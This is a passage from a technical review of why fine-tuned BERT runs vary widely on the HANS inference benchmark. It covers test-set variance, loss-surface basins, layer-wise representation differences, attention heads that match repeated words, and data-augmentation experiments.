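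### Whether the differences between runs are real

A run might score high only because it was lucky on the particular sentences in the test. Jordan (2023) developed a way to check this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. He trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The best quarter of runs on one half beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points on the other half, so their advantage on the first half came almost entirely from the particular images in it.

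Jordan then derived an estimate of how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar examples. In the notation above it is

*N*/(*N* − 1) × [Var(Acc) − (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*C*ᵢ)]

The bracket equals the covariance term of Zhou and colleagues, so that term measures real differences between runs. For BERT-base on MNLI, these differences are about 0.16 points. On the 5,000 lexical overlap pairs, the independent part is so small that nearly all of the 12 points are real differences. A run that got 55% of these pairs right would get about 55% right on 5,000 new pairs from the same five templates.

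Other results in Jordan's paper fit this contrast. He fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases in news text and tested it on more of the same text. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but he estimates that real differences between the runs had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. He also trained 1,000 image classifiers on photographs. The real differences between them had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on new photographs of the same kind and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. Image classifiers therefore also differ more between runs when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan writes that the reason is unknown.

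This method treats the test set as a sample from a larger population. For HANS, that population is the sentence pairs its templates can produce, so the estimate doesn't show that the best run on HANS would also be best on other kinds of sentence pairs with overlapping words.

### Different rules or a shifted boundary

McCoy and colleagues conclude that their models "have nevertheless learned highly variable representations of syntax". On this view, some runs learned to track who did what to whom, and others did not. But the runs could also have learned almost the same thing and differ only in where they place the boundary between "entailment" and the other labels. If the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs all lie close to that boundary, a small shift in it would change the answers to hundreds of nearly identical sentences at once. The published figures allow some checks on these two explanations.

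One check concerns the sentences with swapped subject and object. If each run had either learned to tell subjects from objects or failed to, it would score close to 100% or close to 0% on them. With a mean of 19%, this would give a standard deviation of

√(0.19 × 0.81) ≈ 0.39

or 39 points. The observed figure is 17 points, and the best run reached only 66%. That run rejected the swap for some combinations of nouns and verbs and accepted it for others. So the runs differ by degree, and none of them learned the rule in full. By the same reasoning, a single yes-or-no decision for the whole template would also produce scores near 0% or 100%, so the individual words must matter too.

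Another check is whether a run that does well on one construction also does well on the others. If accuracies on the five lexical overlap constructions varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be

√(17² + 18² + 14² + 15² + 1²) / 5 ≈ 6.4 points

If scores on the five constructions were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of their average would be (17 + 18 + 14 + 15 + 1) / 5 = 13 points, close to the observed 12. The extremes also suggest that the scores vary together. The lowest scores on the five constructions average 5%, which is also the lowest score of any run on the whole category, so apart from rounding, the worst run must have been the worst on every construction. The highest scores average 57%, close to the best run's overall score of 55%.

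The difference between good and bad runs affects sentences with swapped subjects, prepositional phrases, relative clauses and nouns joined by "and". These are different constructions, which is evidence against the spread coming from one decision about one kind of sentence.

A general lean towards or away from "entailment" can't fully explain this. Runs rejected up to 76% of the non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases, yet every run accepted at least 98% of the entailed ones. Every run also accepted at least 99% of the entailed passives, whose hypotheses reverse the order of the two nouns, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors". The better runs were therefore not simply rejecting every reversal. Only the pairs with "and" show clear signs of a lean, since accuracy on the entailed ones ranged from 72% to 92%.

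The explanation that fits best is that all the runs are somewhat sensitive to sentence structure but differ in how often this outweighs the influence of shared words. Labels alone can't show whether the runs differ in their encoders or in their classifiers. Delbari and Pilehvar's result with new classifiers on frozen encoders makes a difference in the classifiers plausible, although they did not compare good and bad runs. McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 models, so others can compare the probabilities each model gives to entailed and non-entailed pairs.

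### Repeating the pretraining

The 100 runs repeat only fine-tuning, the last stage of training. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the models might vary even more if each one were also pretrained separately, but their runs can't test this because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

There is a statistical reason to expect more variation if BERT's pretraining were repeated too. With many pretrained copies, each fine-tuned many times, the total variance would be the average variance among runs from the same copy plus the variance between the copies' averages, and the second part can't be negative. If other copies vary as much in fine-tuning as the published one does, repeating the pretraining can only increase the spread or leave it unchanged. The published copy might be unusually variable, however, and 100 runs from one copy can't rule that out.

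Zhou and colleagues found that pretraining can matter a great deal. RoBERTa-base scored 72.5% on HANS, ten points more than BERT-base, and the standard deviations among runs of the two models were 1.0 and 1.5 points. RoBERTa's developers pretrained it on about ten times as much data, so the gap reflects better pretraining as well as chance.

The mean of 28% therefore describes fine-tuning from one set of pretrained weights. Finding out whether it is typical of the BERT-base architecture would require fine-tuning several separately pretrained copies.

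### A replication from 2026

Researchers still use BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI as a baseline. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained it with three random seeds and compared it with models from which they had tried to remove automatically discovered shortcuts. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation, in percent, for their plain BERT and for the 100 runs.

| Test | 100 runs | UNMASK baseline, 3 runs |
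|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 84 (range 83.6 to 84.8) | 84.6 ± 0.2 |
| Non-entailed: lexical overlap | 28 ± 12 | 9.5 ± 9.8 |
| Non-entailed: subsequence | 5 ± 2 | 1.4 ± 1.2 |
| Non-entailed: constituent | 13 ± 4 | 5.3 ± 0.9 |

The replication confirms that the MNLI score is stable across runs while the lexical overlap score is not. Its three lexical overlap scores have a mean of 9.5% and a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Since scores can't fall below zero, the best run must have scored about 20% and the other two averaged about 4%.

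The mean is far lower than in the 100-run study, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The average of three runs drawn from the earlier distribution would have a standard error of 12/√3 ≈ 7 points, and 9.5% is 2.7 standard errors below 28%. The means for the other two categories are also about three standard errors lower.

However, Ravuru and Srivastava used a different recipe, with up to five passes over the data, a low learning rate and effective batches of 1,024 pairs. Their models received at most about 1,900 updates, compared with about 37,000 in the usual recipe. It is unclear which of these differences lowered the HANS scores, but no change is apparent from the MNLI score.

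The comparison in *UNMASK* shows how hard it is to judge methods from only a few runs. The debiased BERT averaged 54.3% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs when it used shortcuts found by the paper's own method. It scored about 40% with shortcuts found by each of three simpler methods. But the 54.3% is an average of three runs that scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%, so one of them did worse than all three alternatives. Ravuru and Srivastava warn that the comparison is only a reference point because they ran the alternatives with a single seed. However, their table gives a standard deviation for each alternative, which can't be calculated from one run.

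### What a sound report of results needs

The number of runs determines how small a difference between two recipes a study can detect. The next table assumes that both recipes have a standard deviation of 12 points on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, as in the 100-run study. The last column is twice the standard error of the difference, a common rough threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

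| Runs per recipe | Standard error of the mean | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points | 34 points |
| 3 | 7 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 4 points | 11 points |
| 25 | 2.4 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is uncertain. For this category, Ravuru and Srivastava estimated standard deviations of 10 points for their plain BERT and 19 points for their debiased BERT.

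Both McCoy and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues recommend testing several runs. Their results also suggest what else a report should include:

- The mean, the standard deviation and the lowest and highest run. The mean of 28% alone would not tell a reader that some runs scored 5% and others 55%.
- Separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs and for each construction. A single HANS score shrinks a 12-point standard deviation to about 2 points and hides the constructions on which every run fails.
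- The two parts of the variance. Zhou and colleagues ask researchers to report the single-answer part and the covariance separately. A large covariance warns that many test pairs are close to repeats of one another, so that a set of 5,000 pairs contains much less information than its size suggests.
- The full recipe, including the training corpora, the batch size, the number of updates and the pretrained weights. Two recipes with the same MNLI accuracy can have very different averages on HANS.
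- How the researchers chose the model they report. If scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the best of ten runs would score about 46% on average, with no improvement in the method. Anyone who uses HANS to choose a run or a checkpoint needs other data to test it. Zhou and colleagues advise against using such sets for benchmark scores at all, because models easily overfit to them.

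## The loss surface and the layers where the runs differ

McCoy and colleagues published the weights of their 100 BERT runs, which scored between 5% and 55% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, so other researchers could compare the networks directly. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that the runs had ended up in two separate regions of weight space and that the 12 runs in the smaller region relied heavily on word overlap.

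### Averaging the weights of two runs

A fine-tuned copy of BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, so it corresponds to a point in a space with 110 million dimensions. The height of the loss surface at each point is the model's average loss on a fixed set of MNLI pairs. Fine-tuning starts at the published BERT weights and moves downhill. The 100 runs started from almost the same point, and each ended at a different one.

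To examine the surface between two runs with weights θ₁ and θ₂, Juneja and colleagues interpolated between them, which means mixing the two lists number by number:

θ(α) = α θ₁ + (1 − α) θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two runs' weights. Each mixture is a complete network, so one can test it on MNLI like any other. The two runs are linearly connected if the loss stays low for every α, and separated by a barrier if it rises in between.

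Earlier work gave little reason to expect loss barriers between the 100 BERT runs, which all start from the same checkpoint. Researchers in image classification had found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are linearly connected. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to combine several models into one, still describes a shared starting checkpoint as critical for this.

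Juneja and colleagues first took the five best and the five worst runs on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. They measured the loss on 512 MNLI pairs at steps of 0.1 in α. Good runs were well connected to one another, and so were bad runs. But the line between a good run and a bad run tended to pass through networks with higher loss and lower accuracy on MNLI.

Mixtures of two bad runs had a clearly lower loss on the HANS pairs than the bad runs themselves, although their accuracy did not always improve. The region around the bad runs therefore contains somewhat better networks than fine-tuning found there.

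### Barrier height and the convexity gap

Barrier height, a measure from earlier work, is the furthest that the loss along the line rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at its two ends:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(α θ₁ + (1 − α) θ₂) − (α L(θ₁) + (1 − α) L(θ₂)) ]

Here L is the loss. This measure can miss a hump if the loss dips first, so Juneja and colleagues defined the convexity gap. It is the largest barrier height on any part of the line:

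CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β and γ of BH(γ θ₁ + (1 − γ) θ₂, β θ₁ + (1 − β) θ₂)

The values of β and γ, both between 0 and 1, pick the two ends of the part. Three invented lines show the difference.

| Shape of the line | Loss at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Barrier height | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.50, 0.40, 0.37, 0.40, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Hump | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
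| Two dips | 0.50, 0.35, 0.45, 0.35, 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the last row the loss never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier height is zero. But between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 the loss rises from 0.35 to 0.45 and falls back to 0.35. The barrier height of that part is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10, and no other part has a larger one, so the convexity gap is 0.10. Models moving downhill from the two ends would settle in different dips.

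Juneja and colleagues define a basin as a convex region in which the loss of any weighted average of models exceeds the same weighted average of their losses by at most a small amount ε. Two models in such a basin have a convexity gap of at most ε. Small gaps between all pairs don't guarantee a basin, since the loss can be low along the lines between three models but higher in the middle of the triangle they form. When Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three runs, they saw a small central barrier even when all three runs were good or all three were bad. The barrier was much larger when the three runs included both kinds.

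### Two basins among the 100 runs

Juneja and colleagues calculated the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 runs, using only MNLI data. They then split the runs into two groups with spectral clustering, which turns the gaps into coordinates that place runs with small gaps between them close together. The table shows each group's mean accuracy and standard deviation, in percent.

| Test | Larger basin (88 runs) | Smaller basin (12 runs) |
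|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 83.9 ± 0.2 |
| Non-entailed: lexical overlap | 30.1 ± 11.0 | 9.6 ± 3.3 |

The best of the 12 runs in the smaller basin scored about 16% on the HANS pairs.

A clustering method set to find two groups will always return two, so the split alone is weak evidence, and the gaps are more informative. When Juneja and colleagues sorted the runs by HANS score and coloured each pair by its gap, connected groups of runs appeared as blocks. A run's position relative to the two cluster centres also predicted its HANS score. The correlation was −0.65 when they measured the loss on only 256 MNLI pairs, and stronger with 512. When they used barrier height instead of the gap, it was −0.49. Gaps calculated from the loss on the training set also predicted HANS scores, so the result doesn't depend on the MNLI development set.

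The basins account for only part of the spread on HANS. The variance inside them, weighted by their size, is

0.88 × 11.0² + 0.12 × 3.3² ≈ 108

and the difference between their means adds

0.88 × 0.12 × (30.1 − 9.6)² ≈ 44

The total variance of 152 matches the standard deviation of 12 points that McCoy and colleagues found for all 100 runs. Basin membership explains about 29% of this variance. The standard deviation would still be 11 points without the smaller basin, which mostly adds a cluster of very low scores to an already wide distribution. Position within the larger basin explains some of the remaining variation, because runs near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller basin.

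### How the two groups treat the heuristics

Juneja and colleagues call runs that score high on the lexical overlap pairs "generalizing" and runs that score low "heuristic". They describe the larger basin as syntax-aware and the smaller one as syntax-unaware, containing runs that behave like a bag-of-words model.

The word "generalizing" fits only one part of HANS, because the best runs on the non-entailed constituent pairs tend to be in the smaller basin. Juneja and colleagues argue that a model must be able to recognise a complete clause before it can use the constituent heuristic, which assumes that the premise entails every such clause. On this account, the runs in the larger basin have learned some syntax and used part of it for another shortcut. Runs that do well on the constituent pairs also tend to have lower MNLI accuracy, so they are less likely to have found a better way of doing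 the task.

This explanation leaves a puzzle. Every constituent pair in HANS also has full lexical overlap, so a run that strictly followed the lexical overlap heuristic would get all the non-entailed constituent pairs wrong. The smaller basin may do better on these pairs because of individual words. The premises often contain "unless", "probably" or "or", and a model could learn that such words make entailment less likely without knowing which clause they affect, as Decomposable Attention seems to have done. Juneja and colleagues did not test this. The difference between the basins is also small in absolute terms, since none of the 100 runs got more than 24% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right.

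Runs in the smaller basin might ignore word position, which is a narrower fault than ignoring syntax. Juneja and colleagues reject this explanation because a model that ignores position should score differently on the subsequence pairs, and basin membership predicts those scores poorly. Runs in the smaller basin do tend to score lower on those pairs, but the clusters are much less distinct. All 100 runs score between 1% and 14% on them, so the basins could not differ by much.

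### Whether a basin is a strategy

The study's title presents linear connectivity as a guide to "generalization strategies". This holds only if models in different basins treat sentences differently, and if that difference, rather than something else, causes the barriers.

Some researchers associate poor generalisation with sharp minima, where a tiny change in the weights raises the loss a lot. If the bad runs sat in sharper minima, the loss would rise along lines leading away from them for that reason alone. Juneja and colleagues measured how much the loss could rise within a tiny region around each run. Sharpness predicted the HANS scores poorly and the basins predicted them far better, so sharpness is an unlikely explanation.

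The basins may also differ in general quality, which is harder to rule out. The smaller basin is half a point worse on MNLI, about 49 pairs out of 9,815. Juneja and colleagues reply that all 12 of its runs score at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger basin's mean on the lexical overlap pairs, but only 1.0 below it on MNLI. However, the gap between the basins' means is larger on MNLI, at about 2.5 standard deviations, than on the HANS pairs, at 1.9. The results on the two tests are too similar to show whether the basins differ in HANS behaviour specifically or in accuracy generally. The smaller basin's better performance on the constituent pairs is stronger evidence against a difference in general quality, because generally worse models should not do better there.

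Results on two other tasks are mixed. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the Quora question pairs and again found two clusters. The clusters' F1 scores were 87.9% and 87.2% on ordinary Quora pairs and 43.6% and 42.4% on PAWS, where reordered words often change the meaning. The gap between the clusters is seven standard deviations on the ordinary pairs and only 2.4 on PAWS. Juneja and colleagues concede that reliance on word overlap, as PAWS measures it, may not be what distinguishes these two basins. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, loss barriers separated one run out of 48 from the rest. That run matched the others on the standard test and beat them on sentences from linguistics papers not used in training, but a single run is weak evidence.

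Distance between the runs might also explain the barriers. Euclidean distance between their weights gave equally clear clusters and also predicted the HANS scores, so the convexity gap might only reflect how far apart two runs are. Juneja and colleagues found that the gap grows more slowly with distance inside a basin than between basins, which would not happen if the gap depended on distance alone. But they found no sharp division between the two cases, and they allow that distance may be the property that matters most.

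A barrier can also be an artefact of how networks store their computations. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, but averaging the original and reordered networks gives a network whose outputs are nonsense. Juneja and colleagues searched for a reordering that would align the runs better and found that they were already aligned, but their search did not cover every kind of symmetry. *BUMP* (2026) credits a 2025 study with first demonstrating linear connectivity for Transformers. That study accounted for a broader class of symmetries than reordering. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes a finding that many failures of linear connectivity come from correctable statistical artefacts. Until someone applies such corrections to the 100 BERT runs, it is uncertain how much of the barrier would remain.

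Even a real barrier between two runs does not rule out a low-loss path around it. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between good and bad runs along which the MNLI loss stayed almost constant. The loss on the HANS pairs rose along these paths, so they pass through many networks that do well on MNLI and use the overlap heuristic. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) proves that such curved paths exist even between two models that rely on completely different mechanisms. It also conjectures that two models rely on different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, once symmetries are accounted for. The conjecture does not imply that linearly connected models work alike, and the 88 runs in the larger basin, with their standard deviation of 11 points, suggest that they can differ a good deal.

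Two further experiments by Juneja and colleagues show that the clusters depend on the training recipe:

- **RoBERTa.** When they fine-tuned RoBERTa, which also does better on HANS, the gaps were about as large as BERT's but formed no clear clusters.
- **Training the classifier first.** They trained only the classifier with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuned everything. With the encoder frozen, training the classifier is a convex problem with a single lowest loss, so all runs begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. The gaps shrank dramatically and the clusters almost disappeared, apart from a slight outlier.

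The scores on the lexical overlap pairs shifted only slightly in the second experiment. If nearly all runs share one basin and their HANS scores are still spread out, separate basins can't be the main source of the spread. The experiment also suggests that the classifier's random starting weights are one cause of the split.

Other researchers now use shared basins as a sign that models have learned something in common. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) reports on adapters, small sets of added weights, trained for NLI in English and in other languages. It found no loss barrier between the English adapter and the others, and takes this to mean that the English adapter already works in the other languages. The study did not test the overlap heuristics, but it shows that fine-tuning on NLI need not produce separate basins.

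### Clusters during training

Bad runs might only need more training to reach the larger basin. Juneja and colleagues tested this on the paraphrase task by repeating the clustering at three stages of fine-tuning. Some bad runs near the boundary between the clusters moved towards the better cluster. Runs near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre as training went on.

They conclude that basins trap runs and that one might predict a run's final heuristics early in training. For MNLI they compared only the finished runs, so the evidence for trapping comes entirely from the paraphrase runs. The paraphrase clusters differ by just 1.2 points on PAWS, so there is clearer evidence that runs become fixed in a region of the loss surface than that they become fixed in a way of judging sentences.

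### The last quarter of the network

The weights of two runs differ in all 12 layers, and the convexity gap can't show which layers matter. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for where the runs diverge. Out of 100 runs, they took the ten that did best and the ten that did worst on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, and compared them in two ways.

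They first used model stitching, which meant building a new network from the lower layers of one run and the upper layers of another, with no adjustment in between, and measuring its accuracy on MNLI. The accuracy stays high if the upper layers can use what the lower layers produce. They did this at each depth for all 190 pairs among the 20 runs.

Joining two runs early in the network lowered accuracy very little, whichever runs were combined. When more than about 75% of the layers (nine of the 12) came from the run supplying the lower layers, combining a good run with a bad one lowered accuracy significantly, while combining two good runs or two bad runs still lowered it very little.

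They also compared the lists of numbers that two runs produce at each layer for the same MNLI pairs. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), defined as

CKA = ‖A₁₂‖² / (‖A₁₁‖ ‖A₂₂‖)

A₁₂ is the table of covariances between the numbers of run 1 and those of run 2, and A₁₁ and A₂₂ are the same tables for each run with itself. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A higher value means more similar layers. The similarity depended on whether the runs were good or bad in the later layers but not in the early ones. When Brown and colleagues combined the values for all layers into one distance, the good and bad runs formed two distinct clusters.

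CKA compares layers of the encoder and ignores the classifier on top, so the difference it finds between good and bad runs lies in the encoder, not only in where the classifier draws its boundary. The runs' predicted labels alone could not establish this. Stitching also supports it, because the upper layers of one bad run worked well on top of the lower layers of another, even though each run started with its own random classifier.

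Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs learn generally useful features in their early layers and diverge only in the final ones, where some use syntax and others word overlap. Stitching and CKA support the claim about where the runs diverge well, because they show that the late layers of the two groups are incompatible, but they don't show what those layers compute. The study also compared only the best and worst runs. Most of the ten worst probably belong to the smaller basin, so the incompatibility might be a property of the basins in general and only indirectly related to word overlap.

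If the early layers of good and bad runs are nearly interchangeable, a bad run probably has the same information about sentence structure as a good one. This would fit the view of McCoy and colleagues that BERT has such information but doesn't always use it for inference.

### Heads that match repeated words

Showing that a network computes overlap requires changing something inside it and observing the effect on its answers. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, came closest to doing this for the overlap heuristics. They fine-tuned one BERT-base model on MNLI for five epochs. With this longer training, it did much better than the 100 runs on some HANS pairs.

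BERT-base has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer. A head lets each word piece collect information from other positions in the text, with a weight for each position. Bhaskar and colleagues searched for smaller networks inside the model by switching off some of the heads while keeping the answers on MNLI as close as possible to the full model's. To switch a head off, they replaced its output with its average output over the training data. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds.

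With half of the components switched off, all 12 smaller networks stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. Their accuracy on clauses under "if", for instance, ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% switched off, the networks still got 74% to 76% on MNLI, but they got almost none of the non-entailed HANS pairs right. Much of BERT's MNLI accuracy thus requires only the behaviour the heuristics describe.

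The results contradict the idea that the model contains two rival networks, one for the heuristic and one for syntax, and that training favours one of them. Nine heads appeared in every smaller network, even those that failed completely on HANS. By chance, essentially no heads would appear in all of them. The same nine were present in training just before the HANS scores started to rise. As the scores rose, the smallest network that could match the full model on HANS became larger, which suggests that the model added heads to those it already had.

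Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, so they seem to detect word overlap. Others attend to the previous or next word or to the marker between the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the "heuristic core".

If these heads produced the heuristic, switching them off should make the model more accurate on the non-entailed HANS pairs. The table shows the results in percent, with each head named by its layer and number.

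| Heads switched off | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Prepositional phrase | Clause under "if" | Clause under "said" or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One outside the nine (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
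| All three | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Switching off these heads made the model worse on HANS, and its accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects fell from 86.7% to 3.6%. To detect that a hypothesis reverses who did what, a network first has to match its nouns with the same nouns in the premise. The model therefore needs the heads that find repeated words to answer correctly, and removing them can't fix its reliance on the heuristic.

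In the last row, the model without the three heads answered "entailment" for nearly all the swapped pairs. At least two of the three probably detect word overlap, since Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that they already did so before fine-tuning. The answer "entailment" therefore doesn't seem to depend on a strong signal from these heads. It looks more like a default that applies unless later computations override it. However, other heads that match words were still working, so the experiment doesn't rule out an overlap check elsewhere.

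Removing heads from RoBERTa had a similar but smaller effect. But in GPT-2, which reads only from left to right, switching off one head raised accuracy on non-entailed clauses under "if" from 47.4% to 57.6%, while switching off others lowered it to 34.5%. The first head may promote the wrong answer, but switching it off also lowered accuracy on entailed clauses under "since" by about 4 points, so part of the gain may be a general shift away from "entailment".

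The study examined one fine-tuned BERT and did not compare good and bad runs among the 100, but its results fit those of Brown and colleagues. The three most important heads are in layers 2 to 4, in the part of the network that good and bad runs have in common. The runs may differ in how much their later layers use the output of such heads.

### Other interventions

*A Win-win Deal* (2022) reports finding smaller networks inside a fine-tuned BERT that get nearly 100% on HANS and do almost as well as the full model on MNLI. This seems to conflict with *The Heuristic Core*, where Bhaskar and colleagues found no smaller network that did as well on HANS as the full model. But choosing what to keep is itself a form of training, and with enough freedom it can produce behaviour the full model never had. Bhaskar and colleagues avoided this by keeping or removing whole heads and by matching the full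 model's predictions.

Another way to intervene is to edit the input. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs to remove a suspected shortcut, such as high word overlap, while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. A second language model checked the edits. They concluded that the classifier used a shortcut if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated label. Their tests confirmed nine of ten candidate shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and recovered the known overlap and negation biases. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between overlap and errors, though the rewriting changes more than overlap. It also shows that overlap in the input affects the answer, but not how the network detects it.

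For other shortcuts and linguistic abilities, researchers have traced more of the path from input to answer. They run a model on one input, insert internal values recorded on another, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes this for a text classifier that had learned to associate particular names with a label. An early layer retrieves information tied to the name, and a few heads use it to push the output towards the label. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) describes similar swaps in a BERT model for NLI, but for relations between word meanings and negation. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, located a small set of heads that link a word such as "who" to the verb it belongs with, across seven constructions.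 A model needs this ability, among others, for HANS pairs with relative clauses. No study seems to have traced a comparable path for word overlap, from the repeated words through particular heads to the answer "entailment".

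## Experiments that change the training examples

The early layers of the best and worst fine-tuned BERTs are nearly interchangeable, which suggests that even the worst models contain information about sentence structure that they don't use. Researchers can test this by adding a few well-chosen training examples, which should be enough to make a model use the information if it is already there.

### Two explanations

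Min and colleagues consider two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, pretraining did not give BERT some of the syntactic information that HANS requires. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT extracts this information but doesn't use it, because very few MNLI pairs show that syntax matters for the label.

Suppose someone adds pairs of one construction to MNLI, such as sentences with the subject and object swapped. The hypotheses predict different results.

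| | Representational Inadequacy | Missed Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Added pairs needed | Many | Few |
| Accuracy on other constructions | Hardly changes | Rises too |

Both hypotheses could be true, each for different constructions.

### Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues ran the first such test in the HANS paper. They generated 30,000 new pairs from the 30 HANS templates, leaving out any pair that appears in HANS. They added these to the MNLI training set, making it about 8% larger, and retrained all four of their models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

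| Model | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | MNLI, before | MNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

The failure nearly disappeared, except in Decomposable Attention, which has no access to word order and so can't detect when the subject and object are swapped. All four models still got at least 92% of the entailed pairs right in each category.

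This result fits both hypotheses. BERT may have connected syntactic information from pretraining to the labels, or it may have learned 30 templates from scratch, with 1,000 examples of each. ESIM had no pretraining like BERT's and also got 100% of the non-entailed pairs right, so pretrained syntax isn't necessary for a perfect score on those pairs.

To see whether the models had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, each time withholding six of the 30 constructions from the added pairs and testing on those six. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on nine kinds of non-entailed pair and on the most similar entailed pairs, where HANS has any.

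| Withheld construction | Non-entailed, MNLI only | Non-entailed, after augmentation | Entailed, MNLI only | Entailed, after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| Prepositional phrase | 25 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Relative clause | 18 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 39 | 8 | 77 | 100 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clause under "if" (entailed: "because") | 50 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
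| Clause outside "if" (entailed: "although") | 0 | 17 | 100 | 97 |
| Clause under "said" (entailed: "remembered") | 22 | 98 | 99 | 43 |
| Adverb | 8 | 84 | 100 | 96 |

The first three rows and the last are clear successes. The added data contained no pairs with sentence-initial adverbs, yet BERT rejected most pairs with "probably" and accepted nearly all pairs with "certainly".

McCoy and colleagues withheld entailed passives from BERT's training data in one experiment and non-entailed passives in another, leaving in the passives with the opposite label. BERT scored 0% on the withheld passives both times. When it had seen only non-entailed passives, it rejected every entailed one, though it had accepted all of them before. It had apparently learned to assign one label to any pair with a passive premise.

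The 100% result for clauses under "if" is also less of a success than it looks. Before augmentation, BERT rejected half of these clauses and almost none of those under "because". After augmentation with examples that contained neither construction, it rejected nearly all of both, and so lost a distinction it had partly made.

Across all 30 withheld constructions, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on non-entailed pairs and fell from 97% to 73% on entailed pairs. Its overall average rose from 55% to 64%. Much of the improvement on non-entailed pairs therefore came from BERT predicting "non-entailment" more often in general, although some came from better distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs.

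McCoy and colleagues found that the improvement transferred to the comparatives of Dasgupta and colleagues. With the full set of added pairs, accuracy on the non-entailed comparatives rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on the entailed comparatives stayed at 100%, so a general shift toward predicting non-entailment can't explain the transfer.

### Adding a few hundred inverted sentences

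Training on HANS-like examples can't show how few examples a model needs, or whether it learns from sentences that look nothing like the test sentences. Min and colleagues made their added pairs from MNLI's own sentences. They used MNLI's parse trees to find sentences with a subject, a verb and one object, in which the subject and object were full noun phrases and the verb was not "be" or "have". They excluded the telephone transcripts, whose parses contain more errors.

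They applied two changes to these sentences. Inversion swaps the subject and object, which usually changes the meaning. Passivization turns an active sentence into a passive one, which keeps the meaning unless the subject and object have also been swapped. For each change they built pairs in two ways:

- **From the original premise.** They kept the MNLI premise and changed the hypothesis. "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" then comes with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labelled neutral.
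- **From a single sentence.** They dropped the premise and used the original hypothesis in its place. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" then comes with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", again not entailed.

The added sets had 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs, and the largest is about 0.3% of MNLI. As a control, they shuffled the words of MNLI premises and hypotheses and labeled the resulting pairs at random. They fine-tuned BERT-base five times with each added set, or 15 times for inversion from a single sentence, and used the 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues as the baseline. The table gives mean accuracy, in percent, on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs of HANS.

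| Added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
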